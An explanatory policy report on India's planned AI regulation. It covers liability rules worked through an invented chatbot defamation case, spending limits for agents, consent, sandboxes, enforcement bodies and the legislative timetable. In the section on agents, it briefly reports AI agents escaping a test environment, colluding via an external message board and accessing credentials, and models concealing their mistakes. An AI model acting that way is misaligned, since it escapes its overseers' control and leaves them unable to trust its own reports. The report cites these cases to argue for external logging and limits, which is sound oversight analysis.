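An invented case makes the differences easier to see. Suresh Patil sells hardware in Nagpur and has an account at a large bank. A supplier considering giving him goods on credit asks the bank's public chatbot about him. The chatbot falsely replies that Patil was convicted of fraud in 2019. The supplier cancels the deal, and Patil loses ₹10 lakh (one million rupees).

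The bank runs its chatbot on a model from an American developer with no office in India. The developer had warned customers that the model's answers sometimes include made-up criminal records, and had supplied a filter to block such answers. The bank left the filter off and never tested the chatbot's answers about named people.

The supplier matters to the case because defamation requires publication, meaning that someone other than the victim received the statement. IndiaMart's complaint of disparagement failed at the interim stage partly because the court saw no publication. If Patil alone had read the chatbot's answer, he would probably have had no claim for defamation.

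Under existing law, Patil's best claim is against the bank. The chatbot answers customers in the bank's name, so the bank would have a weak argument that the sentence was third-party information because it came from the developer's model. Civil defamation in India follows the English common law, under which a private claimant does not generally have to prove carelessness. If the court treats the statement as the bank's own, the bank pays the full ₹10 lakh.

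#### Liability for fault

Most Indian liability law is based on fault, as Menon and colleagues explain. The victim has to prove that the company owed a duty of care and broke it, and that the breach caused harm and a real loss. If a new Act applied this rule to AI, Patil could use the missing tests and the unused filter as evidence against the bank. The bank would then pay ₹10 lakh, and the developer would probably pay nothing because it gave a warning and a remedy. Patil would get nothing from either company without that evidence.

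The main difficulty is getting evidence. The test records are on the bank's computers, and even developers cannot always tell why a model produced a particular sentence. Menon and colleagues would let claimants demand relevant records and would let courts presume causation in some cases, as the EU's revised product liability rules do. The bank might then have to show that the filter would not have blocked the answer.

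This helps a great deal when somebody was careless, but not when both companies took reasonable care and the model's output still included a made-up conviction, which can happen with any current language model. In that case Patil would be worse off than under current defamation law, so a new Act based on fault should state that existing claims remain available.

#### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it was careful. India's Consumer Protection Act already makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. The Act would not help Patil, because its definition of harm in product liability cases excludes commercial loss. SEBI has a similar rule that makes firms responsible for all the AI output they rely on, which puts the liability on the deployer.

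If an AI law followed SEBI's approach, the bank would pay ₹10 lakh and Patil would need no evidence about filters. If the law instead made the developer strictly liable, the developer would owe the same sum, but Patil might never collect it. The SPEECH Act, a 2010 US law, bars American courts from enforcing a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech as well as American law does or the defendant would also have lost in an American court. Patil would probably still have to prove fault, in the United States and with American lawyers.

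Companies object that they would pay for errors nobody could have prevented, and that small developers would leave the market or never enter it. The usual reply is to cap compensation and spread the cost through insurance, as India does for road accidents. Section 164 of the Motor Vehicles Act provides a fixed ₹5 lakh for a death and ₹2.5 lakh for a grievous injury without proof of fault, and vehicle owners must carry insurance. A cap of ₹5 lakh would cover half of Patil's loss. Insurers would also have very few past claims on which to base premiums for chatbots, so the first policies might be expensive or full of exclusions.

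#### Liability shared by control

The Calcutta court asked for a law that divides liability among developers and users "in proportion to their control and participation". Menon and colleagues also want responsibility to depend on control. Manish Mohta, the founder of Learningspiral.ai, told Outlook Business that liability should be proportionate and shared among everyone involved. The "graded" liability in the Guidelines is related but also depends on risk and precautions.

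Suppose the judge decides that the bank had 70% of the control, because it chose the model, the settings and the audience, and the developer had 30%. With these invented percentages, the bank owes ₹7 lakh and the developer ₹3 lakh.

A real judge would have no formula for reaching 70%. Each company would hire experts to blame the other, and Patil would wait for the result. If each company owed only its own share and Patil could not collect from the developer, he would be ₹3 lakh short.

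Joint and several liability solves most of this. Patil could collect the whole ₹10 lakh from the bank, which would then have to recover ₹3 lakh from the developer. Indian judges know the method, and Menon and colleagues note that courts have used it against sellers and manufacturers in consumer cases. It is hard on the bank if the developer refuses to pay, but the bank, unlike Patil, chose the supplier and could have negotiated a guarantee.

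#### Protection in return for safety duties

A law could protect AI companies from liability as section 79 protects intermediaries, but on different conditions. Menon and colleagues suggest that India explore safe harbours based on certification. To qualify, a developer might have to measure how often its model invents facts about people and supply a working filter. A deployer might have to use the filter and correct reported errors within a day.

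In Patil's case, the developer pays nothing because it has met its conditions. The bank loses its protection because it has not met its own. If the bank is liable only for its own 70% share, it pays ₹7 lakh and Patil bears the remaining ₹3 lakh. If the bank had also met its conditions, Patil would bear the full ₹10 lakh.

The objection is that victims bear the loss when a careful company causes an accident, and that companies will aim for the certificate rather than safety. Parliament could answer this by offering a smaller reward, such as protecting compliant companies from fines while leaving them liable for victims' actual losses. This would also be fairer to Patil, who can't check whether a bank is certified before its chatbot discusses him.

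Politicians can also use conditional protection to put pressure on companies. In August 2026 a parliamentary committee warned that Meta could lose its safe harbour if Mark Zuckerberg did not apologise for the brief removal of a Facebook video by Prime Minister Narendra Modi, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta warned of ‘safe harbour’ protection loss over Modi reel row* (2026). Section 79 does not mention apologies, and a parliamentary committee cannot withdraw the protection. But a company with a large business in India may prefer to apologise rather than contest the threat. An AI law could reduce this risk by stating the exact conditions and letting courts decide whether a company has broken them.

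#### Who pays under each rule

The sums below are in lakh rupees and assume that Patil wins wherever the rule allows it.

| Rule | Bank pays | Developer pays | Patil bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present defamation law, if the statement counts as the bank's | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fault, with proof that the bank was careless | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fault, without proof | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Strict liability of the deployer | 10 | 0 | 0 |
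| Strict liability of the developer, if it can be made to pay | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Shared, each paying its own part | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Shared, each owing its own part, but the developer does not pay | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Joint and several, but the developer does not pay | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional protection, only the developer complied | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Conditional protection, both complied | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Joint and several liability, with each company's final share based on how much control it had, looks like the best rule for a case like this. Patil can sue the bank, a company he knows, in a court near his home, and the developer still has a reason to improve its model if the bank can pass on part of the bill. Strict liability for the deployer is simpler and would serve him nearly as well, but it gives the developer less reason to act unless customers insist. Neither rule suits a deepfake made on someone's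 home computer, because there is no deployer to sue.

Contracts would change some of these results. If the bank had paid ₹10 lakh and its contract entitled it to up to ₹2 lakh in compensation from the developer, it could get ₹2 lakh back. This cap would not reduce what Patil can claim, because he never agreed to it. According to Bar and Bench's *When AI gets it wrong, who pays?*, Indian start-ups already depend on disclaimers, caps and indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses), but a disclaimer alone may not protect a company that had no reasonable safeguards.

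The Data Security Council of India has tried to clarify liability for companies whose AI agents come from several suppliers. Rediff's *DSCI Releases India-Focused AI Liability Guide For Agentic AI* (2026) describes the council's October guide as a "live discussion paper" on how existing legal doctrines apply to such systems. Courts do not have to follow the guide, but the council can put the same ideas to AIGEG through its seat on TPEC.

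The bank in this example can afford ₹10 lakh. If Patil's supplier had instead used a credit-checking app from a start-up with ₹3 lakh in its account, Patil could collect at most ₹3 lakh of a ₹10 lakh judgment, unless the law had required the start-up to carry insurance.

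## Setting limits, supervised tests and enforcement

Besides compensation for people who lose money or reputation, the government's reported plan includes measures meant to prevent such losses. In its digest of the Indian Express report of 22 July, Vision IAS listed limits on agentic AI, a consent rule for synthetic content and regulatory sandboxes among the ideas MeitY was considering. Outlook Business added broad risk guidelines for AI companies. None of these ideas is in force, and no official has set out the details on the record. Anantam IAS noted that no draft bill accompanied the report.

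### What agents may do alone

According to Ease My Prep, the government was weighing how much autonomy to allow AI agents. A rule on this has to name particular actions, because some mistakes do much more harm than others. An agent that drafts email replies does little harm when it makes a mistake, but one that sends money or deletes files can do irreversible damage. The law could list the actions that need a person's approval and limit how much money an agent can send.

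The agent that was supposed to renew a ₹6,000 insurance policy bought one for ₹40,000. If payments more than 10% above the expected price had needed fresh approval, it could have spent at most ₹6,600 on the policy without approval. It might still have made five smaller purchases that nobody wanted, so the rule also needs a daily spending limit, which should include spending by any other agents that the first one uses.

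A payment limit is safest when software outside the agent enforces it. If the bank's software refuses the payment, the limit holds even when the model misinterprets its instructions or acts on false information from a fraudulent web page. The RBI already requires fresh authentication for most recurring payments above ₹15,000. An inspector could test a limit on agents by telling one to exceed it and checking whether the payment goes through.

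Recent incidents suggest that instructions to the model are not enough. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) describes how agents escaped a test environment, collaborated through an external message board and accessed credentials linked to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected behaviour, including models concealing mistakes. A regulator therefore cannot rely on an agent's own account of what it did, so the log has to come from the software around it.

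Approval can also fail because people get tired. A user who receives forty requests a day will soon approve them without reading, so a limit that triggers too many requests could be as unsafe as one that triggers too few. In its June draft for lenders, *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), the RBI warns of "decision fatigue" among the staff who oversee AI.

Vision IAS reported that India was examining Singapore's framework for agentic AI as a possible model. Singapore's framework is voluntary guidance, so MeitY would have to decide which parts to make compulsory and set numerical limits for them.

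### What agents may remember

The government was also considering whether agents may keep and reuse data. An agent that books travel may need a passport scan to book a flight, but it does not need the scan a month after the trip. The user might still want the agent to remember a preference for aisle seats. A single retention period would not suit both, so the rule would have to set periods by type of data and purpose.

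The law would also have to define deletion. A company can delete a passport scan and still have the passport number in a backup, in a summary the agent wrote for itself, or in the training data for its next model. But investigators need logs to find out why an agent made a payment. The law could let companies keep these logs for a fixed time, provided they use them only for investigations.

Once in full effect, the DPDP Act will require companies to erase personal data that no longer serves its purpose, with some exceptions. An AI law would add most by forbidding companies to reuse personal data for training or for other customers without separate consent. To test deletion, an inspector could give an agent an invented passport number, ask for it to be deleted and later try to get it back. If the agent repeats the number, the company has broken the erasure rule. The number may still be on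 a server even if the agent doesn't repeat it, so the inspector also needs access to the company's storage.

### Consent for a face or voice

A consent rule would go further than the 2026 amendments to the IT Rules. It could make even an honestly labelled video unlawful if the person in it had not agreed.

Such a rule would have to specify what the person agreed to. A Tamil actor might let a studio clone her voice to dub one film, and then hear the clone in an advertisement for a loan app. Consent should therefore cover a stated use and period, and the law should specify what happens to existing copies if someone withdraws consent. The law would also need provisions for children and the dead.

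Makers of voice-cloning tools can check consent fairly well. They can have the speaker read a random sentence aloud and compare that reading with the recording the user wants to clone. This would stop a fraudster who has only an old recording, unless they can clone the voice elsewhere and play the clone to the tool. It would not affect tools that people run on their own computers. Companies would also have to handle more voice and face data, which thieves could steal.

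The greater danger is that the rule would protect politicians from satire. A comedian who puts a minister's face on a dancing cricketer is unlikely to get the minister's permission. Parliament should exempt parody, news and commentary that do not deceive anyone, and leave disputed cases to the courts. Parliament could keep the rule strict for private people, particularly in sexual images.

### Grading companies by risk

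Outlook Business reported that the risk guidelines might define safeguards and responsibilities for companies that develop and deploy AI. To work, the guidelines would need to specify who grades a product, on what grounds, and what a company must do at each grade. AIGEG's "deploy, pilot or defer" labels cannot serve as these grades because they largely leave out accuracy and harm.

The RBI's draft is the most detailed Indian example. A lender would grade each model by its importance, its complexity and, for AI, how much autonomy the lender gives it. An important model could not get a low grade just because it is simple. A board committee would have to approve high-risk models, and the lender would review every grade at least once a year.

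The weakness is that lenders would grade themselves. In ThePrint's *A human firmly in the loop* (2026), the lawyer Dhruv Garg called for a uniform high-risk grade for critical uses such as lending algorithms. Garg is right, because a high grade means more work and lenders will be tempted to avoid it. The RBI could fix the grade for a few uses and let lenders grade the rest. It could also compare grades across lenders. If four banks grade a credit-scoring product as high-risk and a fifth grades it as low-risk, the RBI could examine the fifth bank first.

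Experts disagree about whether binding duties should apply to model developers. Chetan Mangalwedhe, founder of TalentiFi-X, told Business Standard that India is "overwhelmingly a deployer of others' models". Mangalwedhe would make rules binding for uses such as hiring, credit and public services, but keep rules for models voluntary until an Indian laboratory trains at frontier scale or a deployed system causes systemic harm. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of the testing company AiEnsured, wants binding oversight of frontier models as well.

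Although Padmanabhuni's company could profit from compulsory tests, the argument for them is stronger here. Rules for deployers would work for a biased hiring tool, but they would not protect a hospital from a criminal who uses a foreign model to break into its computers, because the hospital never deployed that model.

### What a sandbox is

A sandbox is a supervised trial that companies apply to join, so it cannot serve as the general boundary that an official described to Aryan in April. During the trial, a company must keep to agreed limits, which the RBI calls "boundary conditions". The official may have meant these limits, or two separate points may have been merged into one sentence.

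The RBI has run a sandbox since 2019. Under its *Enabling Framework for Regulatory Sandbox* (2024), applicants must be Indian companies or partnerships, banks licensed in India, or financial institutions set up by statute. They need a net worth of at least ₹10 lakh and a product technically ready for the market. The RBI does not give them data or a platform for testing. It may relax requirements such as those on liquidity or management experience, but not those on privacy, data security or customer identity checks. The framework also says the sandbox cannot provide "any legal waivers".

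After about a month of screening, the process ordinarily takes up to nine months:

1. The RBI assesses the application and decides on any relaxations, which takes about six weeks.
2. The company and the RBI spend another six weeks designing the test. They agree on its dates, the type and number of customers, the size of transactions and a cap on customers' losses.
3. The company tests the product on real customers for at most five months and reports every fortnight. It must explain the risks and available compensation, get explicit consent and let customers leave.
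4. The RBI takes about a month to evaluate the results.

The company must carry insurance from the start of the test until three months after leaving it. The RBI can end the test at any time, for example after a data breach or if the product misses its targets. The relaxations end when the test ends. A successful company may still need other approvals before it can sell the product widely.

The results below come from the RBI's *Regulatory Sandbox* notice of April 2025 and a later *Regulatory Sandbox* notice on the fifth group.

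| Theme | Applications | Chosen for testing | Successful exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail payments | 32 | 6 | 6 |
| Cross-border payments | 27 | 8 | 4 |
| Lending to small businesses | 22 | 8 | 5 |
| Preventing financial fraud | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Any theme | 22 | 5 | 1 |
| Rolling applications, to April 2025 | 11 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 123 | 36 | 21 |

The notices do not give the outcome for the other 15 products, some of which may have been withdrawn or still in testing. Thirty-six products in about six years is a small number. A regulator can learn about a few new products from a sandbox of this kind, but could not use it to check every chatbot before launch.

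SEBI's sandbox has had much less use. Its *Regulatory Sandbox* page lists 13 applications up to 26 December 2024. SEBI approved one, a plan to train new mutual fund distributors, and rejected six. The applicants withdrew the other six, including a proposal by Streak AI Technologies and the broker Zerodha for limited algorithmic trading by ordinary investors. According to NASSCOM, SEBI's revised rules have two stages. A company must spend at least three months in the sandbox before moving to the second stage, and it must get users' consent separately for each stage.

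In finance, MeitY would be adding to existing arrangements. An RBI committee has also recommended a dedicated AI sandbox, according to Outlook Business' *RBI Panel Proposes 26-Point Framework to Build AI in Financial Sector*. Trials would be harder in public services, the other field mentioned in July. The RBI and SEBI do not supervise pensions or ration cards, and a pensioner cannot switch to another provider. Her consent to a trial would mean little unless she could still apply through a human official without losing anything.

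### An invented trial of a lending agent

Since April 2025 the RBI has accepted applications on any theme at any time, and its suggested topics include AI and digital lending. Suppose a lender in Jaipur applies with an agent that interviews shopkeepers by chat, reads their bank statements and approves small loans without a loan officer. The RBI and the lender might agree on these terms:

| Term | Rule for the trial |
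|---|---|
| Customer cap | 1,000 borrowers, all of them shopkeepers who have consented |
| Loans | Up to ₹40,000 each, due within 12 weeks; new loans only in the first eight weeks |
| Loss limit | The trial stops if wrongful charges to customers reach ₹5 lakh in total |
| Immediate stop | A loan or debit outside the agent's permission, a leak of customer data, or a gap in the log |
| Evidence for exit | A comparison with human loan officers on overdue loans, approval rates and complaints |

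The lender can lend at most ₹4 crore (₹40 million) under these terms. The loans have to be short because the test lasts about 21 weeks, and the RBI would learn very little about defaults from three-year loans in that time. A loan made at the end of week eight falls due at the end of week 20.

The trial stops when the ₹5 lakh limit is reached, but the lender can owe more than that. The RBI's framework leaves a company fully liable to its customers, so the lender must refund every wrongful charge. After a stop, the agent makes no new loans and human officers take over the existing ones. A shopkeeper halfway through her repayments should not have to repay the rest at once.

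The comparison works best if the lender randomly assigns applicants to the agent or a loan officer, because the two groups should then be similar. Suppose the agent and the officers each make 1,000 loans, and 50 of the agent's loans and 60 of the officers' go overdue. The agent's rate is one percentage point lower, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about three points lower to one point higher. If the RBI had required beforehand that the agent's rate be no more than two points higher than the officers', the agent would pass, but the lender still could not advertise it as better than its staff.

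An agent can also reduce bad loans by refusing more people, so the RBI has to look at approvals. Suppose the agent approved 780 of 1,200 men (65%) and 220 of 400 women (55%), while the officers approved 65% of men and 64% of women. The gap probably comes from the agent, even if the women had newer businesses, as the lender might argue, because random assignment gave the officers similar women and they approved them at almost the same rate as men.

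The RBI should not let this agent pass the trial, even though its borrowers repaid on time. The fortnightly reports would probably have revealed the gap by week eight, leaving the lender time to correct the agent. But the lender would need new evidence on the corrected agent, so it would have to ask for an extension at least a month before the trial ends.

Updates by the supplier could cause the same problem. If the agent runs on a foreign company's model and that company changes the model during the trial, the earlier results are for a version no longer in use. A 2020 SEBI circular required SEBI's approval before any material change during a test. An AI sandbox should have the same condition, and the lender would need a contract that lets it keep the old version until the trial ends.

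### The "techno-legal" solution

On 8 October Vaishnaw said that legislation alone cannot govern AI, IANS reported. The promised consultation paper is meant to underpin a "techno-legal regulatory framework", according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026). The minister has not defined the term precisely in his reported remarks, but the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser published a white paper on it in January 2026.

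The basic idea is to build legal requirements into an AI system's design. In IANS's *Centre releases white paper on strengthening AI governance*, the adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, describes "embedding legal, technical, and institutional safeguards into AI systems by design". *Top 14 Insights from “Techno Legal Whitepaper on Strengthening AI Governance”*, a summary by the law firm AMLEGALS, lists standardised automatic checks, audit trails and low-cost compliance through public infrastructure among the approach's foundations. The payment limit on agents is a simple example, in which the law sets the amount and the bank's software refuses any payment above it.

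This works well for rules about numbers, dates and permissions, but badly for rules that need judgement. Software can check whether a video has a label, but it cannot reliably tell whether viewers will recognise a joke about a minister as a joke.

According to the Independent Directors Databank (2026), the white paper also argues that traditional "command-and-control" laws are insufficient for AI. That may be true, but technical safeguards still need an ordinary legal requirement to use them. The bank that falsely called Suresh Patil a fraudster had a working filter but left it off. A techno-legal rule would have to require the filter, and someone would have to check that the bank was using it.

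### What India can test today

The IndiaAI Safety Institute is the obvious body to develop such checks. According to IndiaAI, the institute's remit includes research, technical tools, guidelines and frameworks. It works on a "hub and spoke" model, in which a small centre relies on universities, companies and government departments for much of the work. In March 2026 the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) still described tools and frameworks as under development.

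The government also supports 13 Responsible AI projects. Nadkarni lists their areas as bias mitigation, explainability, privacy, deepfake detection and risk assessment. The first round included tools for governance testing and algorithm auditing, according to a December reply in the Rajya Sabha (2024). For the second round, a committee chose five projects from more than 400 proposals, according to AI Spectrum India's *India selects five nationwide projects to strengthen safe and trusted AI*.

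These projects match some of the proposed rules fairly well. A bias audit could examine the Jaipur lender's approvals, and a voice detector could help a platform decide whether a recording is synthetic. But government support does not mean that a tool is accurate enough for a regulator to use. A detector with a 1% false alarm rate would wrongly flag 10,000 of every million genuine recordings. Before MeitY bases a duty or a penalty on any of these tools, it should publish their error rates, including for Indian languages and poor phone lines.

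The list has less on frontier models. One second-round project, Anvil, is a tool for finding weaknesses in language models. That is different from measuring whether a model can break into other people's computers, the risk that worried the RBI in June. "Risk assessment" might include such measurement, but nothing in the published list shows that India can do it for the newest models.

Indian testers have an advantage in finding local harms. Padmanabhuni told Business Standard that tests should account for language, regional accents, gender, caste and religion. A foreign laboratory is less likely to notice if a chatbot gives worse medical advice in Bhojpuri than in English.

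### Testing a foreign model without its developer

India could run some tests on a foreign frontier model without the developer's help. Anyone with a paid account can send a model thousands of questions and record the answers. This access is enough to measure how often the model invents facts, shows bias or writes poor Hindi, and to check whether an AI agent exceeds its instructions in a simulated bank.

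Such tests are weaker evidence about rare failures. If 1,000 attempts produce no dangerous answer, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, a model that handles ten million similar requests a day might give 30,000 dangerous answers daily. The developer could also change the model soon after the test or close the testers' account.

Testers with an ordinary account also cannot examine a model before its release or switch off its safeguards. If the model refuses to write an attack on a bank, they cannot tell whether it lacks the ability or its safeguards blocked the request. Somebody who got round the safeguards would find out before the testers did. The September incidents at OpenAI are a further warning, because the public learned of them from the company's own disclosure.

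Indian testers may not even be able to get an account. ThePrint had reported by late June 2026 that India raised the suspension of Anthropic models at the Pax Silica summit, where the United States assured "trusted partners" of access. Open-weight models are much easier to examine, because Indian testers can download them, remove the safeguards and run them for as long as they can pay for the computers.

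For closed models, India could again put pressure on developers through their Indian business customers. The RBI's draft would have lenders write audit rights for themselves and their supervisor into contracts with model suppliers. A lender whose supplier disclosed too little would have to reduce the risk, for example by limiting its use of the model. A law could extend these requirements to hospitals and government departments, but it would still not let India inspect models that developers keep for internal use.

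### Who would enforce the rules

The Safety Institute could run tests, but they would have little effect if companies could ignore the results. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that the EU's AI Office could exercise legal powers under the AI Act, while Britain's AI Safety Institute had no regulatory powers. India's institute is closer to the British one. Enforcement could fall to MeitY, sectoral regulators or a new authority.

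| | MeitY | Sectoral regulators | New AI regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers | Blocks content and sets conditions for safe harbour; little hold over developers | Inspect and direct the companies they supervise | Whatever Parliament grants, possibly including tests before release |
| Staffing | Has technology lawyers and cybersecurity staff, but also promotes the AI industry | Know their sectors; need more AI specialists | Would have to recruit nearly everyone |
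| Penalties | Usually up to ₹1 lakh under the IT Act's general provision, plus compensation | Vary; the RBI can fine a bank ₹1 crore or twice the sum involved | Could depend on a company's turnover |
| Appeals | A tribunal for penalties; the High Courts for blocking orders | A tribunal for SEBI's orders; usually the High Courts for RBI penalties | Whatever route the new Act provides |

MeitY can act quickly against a platform. In January 2026 it ordered X to remove illegal and obscene images made with Grok and to report on the action it had taken against users, according to StartupTalky's *India Govt Considers Stricter AI Governance Framework as Risks Grow*. MeitY has much less power over a developer that doesn't host users' content, and a fine of ₹1 lakh would be insignificant to a large developer.

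Sectoral regulators are the better choice for overseeing deployers. The RBI can inspect the Jaipur lender's records and order it to stop. A new AI regulator might give the lender orders that conflict with the RBI's. Garg raised a similar worry when he called for the RBI's rules to match MeitY's Guidelines.

Nobody has comparable powers over developers. Padmanabhuni wants an independent regulator that can demand tests, investigate incidents, order fixes and delay an unsafe release. Parliament could give these four powers to a small office and leave banks, hospitals and brokers to their existing regulators. The office should be independent of MeitY, which would otherwise be judging companies that it also wants to attract. The office could use the Safety Institute's tests and make companies report serious failures to the national incident database that New Kerala's *India's "Techno-Legal" AI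 Framework Aims to Balance Innovation and Safety* (2026) describes. If reporting stayed voluntary, the most careful companies would probably look the worst because they would report more of their failures.

Even a small office would take time to set up, as the slow start of the Data Protection Board suggests. People who can evaluate frontier models are scarce and can earn far more at the companies they would inspect. The office could begin with perhaps thirty specialists and hire outside laboratories for particular tests, as long as they did not also work for the developer.

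The DPDP Act allows penalties of up to ₹250 crore, a serious sum for most Indian companies but a small one for the largest AI developers. Under competition law, the Competition Commission has been able since 2024 to base fines on a company's worldwide turnover, a power that Apple challenged in the Delhi High Court. A similar provision in an AI law would probably face the same challenge, but it would deter both start-ups and multinationals without ruining the start-ups.

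Appeals matter most when the regulator delays a release. If an appeal takes a year, the delay amounts to a ban, because newer models will have replaced the delayed one by then. The Act could make a delay order expire after 30 days unless a tribunal extends it. The developer would get a quick hearing, and the regulator would have a month to show its evidence.

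## From consultation paper to a law in force

Only Parliament can create a regulator with the power to demand tests or delay a release. As of 6 December 2026, the government was still at the start of that process, and MeitY had not published the consultation paper that Vaishnaw had promised.

A consultation paper describes a problem, sets out options and asks for views, whereas a draft bill contains the wording of a proposed law. News reports sometimes confuse the two, which can make a law seem months closer than it is.

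### The steps and who can skip them

| Step | What requires it | Can the government skip it? |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation paper | Nothing; it is a practice | Yes |
| Draft bill | Parliament needs a text to vote on | No, but it need not publish the draft |
| Public comment | A government policy of 2014 | Yes, if the ministry records its reasons |
| Consultation among ministries | The government's rules of business, made under the Constitution | Only if the prime minister allows it |
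| Cabinet approval | The same rules of business | Only if the prime minister allows it |
| Votes in both Houses | The Constitution | No, though a temporary ordinance can come first |
| Committee review | Nothing, unless a House or its presiding officer refers the bill | Yes |
| President's assent | The Constitution | No |
| Rules | The Act, where it leaves details open | Only if the Act works without them |
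| Commencement | The Act, which fixes a date or lets the government choose one | No, but the government can often wait |

MeitY would decide what the law should do, and lawyers in the law ministry would turn that into a bill. According to a government reply to the Rajya Sabha (2022), the lawyers ordinarily prepare a draft within 30 days. The 30 days start only once the law ministry's legal affairs department has cleared the proposal, so they don't include any time spent arguing over the bill's purpose.

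MeitY would also have to consult the other ministries concerned. The finance ministry, for example, would want to know how much a new regulator would cost. The Government of India's *Manual of Parliamentary Procedures* (2025) then requires the ministry to send the Cabinet a note explaining the need for the law, its scope and its object, along with the views of those consulted. AIGEG could save time by settling disagreements in advance, but the home affairs ministry, which would care about any new offences, has no seat on it.

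The 2014 policy on consultation before legislation came from a committee of the government's most senior civil servants. Under it, ministries should publish a draft bill, or at least its main elements, for a minimum of 30 days. They should also publish the reasons for the law, its cost and its likely effect on fundamental rights and livelihoods. Afterwards they should put a summary of the comments on their website and another in their note to the Cabinet. The policy covers rules as well as bills.

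A ministry that considers consultation impractical or undesirable only has to record why in the Cabinet note, which the public does not normally see. PRS Legislative Research, a body that follows Parliament, accordingly writes in *Rough draft of a bill* that a ministry "may" hold public consultations. Nobody can get an Act annulled just because the ministry ignored the consultation policy. In 2016 the Supreme Court urged Parliament to make open consultation compulsory for rules and regulations, but Parliament has not done so.

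MeitY recently skipped this step with its online gaming bill, publishing no draft before Vaishnaw introduced it in the Lok Sabha, the lower house, on 20 August 2025. Both Houses had passed the bill by the next day, and the President assented on 22 August. An AI bill could pass just as quickly if the government wanted it to and had the votes.

Committee review is Parliament's usual opportunity to question experts about a bill, but only about one bill in six went to a committee between 2019 and 2024. The obvious choice for an AI bill would be the committee on communications and IT, which already knows the subject. Its March report (Lok Sabha Secretariat, 2026) looked at AI in ministries as different as finance and renewable energy.

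The President can send an ordinary bill back once, but must assent if both Houses pass it again. The Constitution sets no deadline for the President's decision. An Act with no start date takes effect on the day of assent. Many Acts instead let the government choose the date, and different dates for different sections, so a law may not take effect until years after Parliament passes it.

Making rules can add to the wait. An earlier edition of the parliamentary manual (Government of India, 2018) records a complaint from the civil aviation ministry that requiring ministries to consult the law ministry twice on the same rules caused delay.

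Members of Parliament can also introduce their own bills, and some have done so on AI and deepfakes. These bills are weak evidence of the government's plans. PRS notes that only 14 private members' bills have ever passed, the last in 1970.

### What Vaishnaw promised in October

On 8 October 2026, at the Indian launch of a World Bank report on AI, Vaishnaw said that the consultation paper would come out within a month. The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I'll request the department to come out with a regulation-focused consultation paper". His wording suggests that the paper was far from finished, though it may only have been his manner of speaking. According to Nadkarni, Krishnan had announced three months earlier that talks with stakeholders and drafting would begin.

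Vaishnaw said the paper would be the basis for later regulations, according to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026). In its photo caption, however, the newspaper reported that he had announced "draft AI regulations" within 30 days, which would have been a much bigger step.

The subjects he announced were:

- safety in the use of AI
- deepfakes
- cybersecurity
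- harm to users
- psychological disorders
- skilling and reskilling
- making sure that no section of society is left behind

He also wanted a "human-first" approach to run through the whole paper.

These subjects would need very different measures. Parliament could require a company to test its chatbot, but retraining workers mostly takes money and teachers, which the government can provide without a new AI law. "Psychological disorders" is the least clear item, and Vaishnaw did not explain the term in his reported remarks. It could mean teenagers becoming dependent on a companion chatbot, which a rule might address by limiting hours of use. It could also mean a chatbot encouraging someone's delusions, in which case a rule would test what the chatbot writes.

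The on-record list does not mention liability, limits on AI agents or sandboxes, although reports in July, based largely on unnamed sources, said MeitY was considering all three. A paper on safety and user harm could easily include them, but it has not yet appeared, and the list is not evidence that MeitY is still considering them.

Vaishnaw also said that "the industry has to take the primary responsibility" for dealing with the risks. Business Standard quoted him slightly differently, as saying that industry would have to undertake the "bulk of these regulations". He might have meant that AI companies must follow strict duties and bear the cost, or that they should write and police most of the standards themselves. Under the second reading, if a bank's chatbot falsely told the bank that a customer had a criminal record, the customer would depend on a code that the companies had agreed among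 themselves. His call for a techno-legal solution fits either reading. The paper could settle this by naming a public authority to check the companies' work.

One measure he announced that day may not need a new law. To make government departments use AI safely, the government will choose a panel of start-ups and other companies, and only these will be able to bid for AI projects in central and state departments. The government could require safety tests to join the panel well before any Act is in force, but this requirement would not cover products that companies sell only to the public.

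### From "within a month" to a delay

Vaishnaw spoke about the paper again on 23 October, at a conference organised by the broadcaster NDTV. According to Hindustan Times, he said it would come in the "coming weeks" but gave no calendar date. This replaced his earlier one-month deadline, which would have ended on 8 November, with a timeline that nobody could check.

According to EconoTimes, the consultation was to gather views from citizens, industry and others. Vaishnaw named banking, insurance, manufacturing and services among the sectors adopting AI quickly, but proposed no duties for them. He also urged the countries with the leading AI industries to agree on principles for evaluating AI. If India waits for such an agreement before it sets its own tests, the law will take much longer.

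On 6 December Hindustan Times reported that the paper was delayed and summarised MeitY's reason, in the newspaper's own words, as "developments in advanced AI models". It linked the delay to global concern about AI and encryption. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI had said in a joint statement that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

News of that kind is a fair reason to rewrite a paper that is partly about cybersecurity, but it does not explain why MeitY missed the original date, which had passed four weeks before the joint statement. The ministry may have had earlier warning, it may have been responding to other advances during the autumn, or the paper may not have been ready. The public evidence does not show which.

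In June, Business Standard's Hindi edition reported that a bill might reach Parliament before the end of 2026. The delay makes that very unlikely. Even if MeitY had published a complete draft bill on 7 December, 30 days of public comment would have lasted until 6 January. The government could still meet the forecast only by skipping or shortening consultation.

A faster timetable that still respected the 2014 policy might look like this, with invented dates:

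1. MeitY publishes the consultation paper on 15 January 2027 and takes comments until 14 February.
2. It decides on its proposals by mid-March, and the law ministry drafts a bill by mid-April.
3. The public comments on the draft until mid-May.
4. MeitY revises it, obtains the views of other ministries and gets Cabinet approval by mid-July.
5. The minister introduces the bill in Parliament's monsoon session, which usually starts in late July.

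Every step in this timetable would have to finish on time, and MeitY has already missed the date for the one before it.

### The data protection law as a timetable

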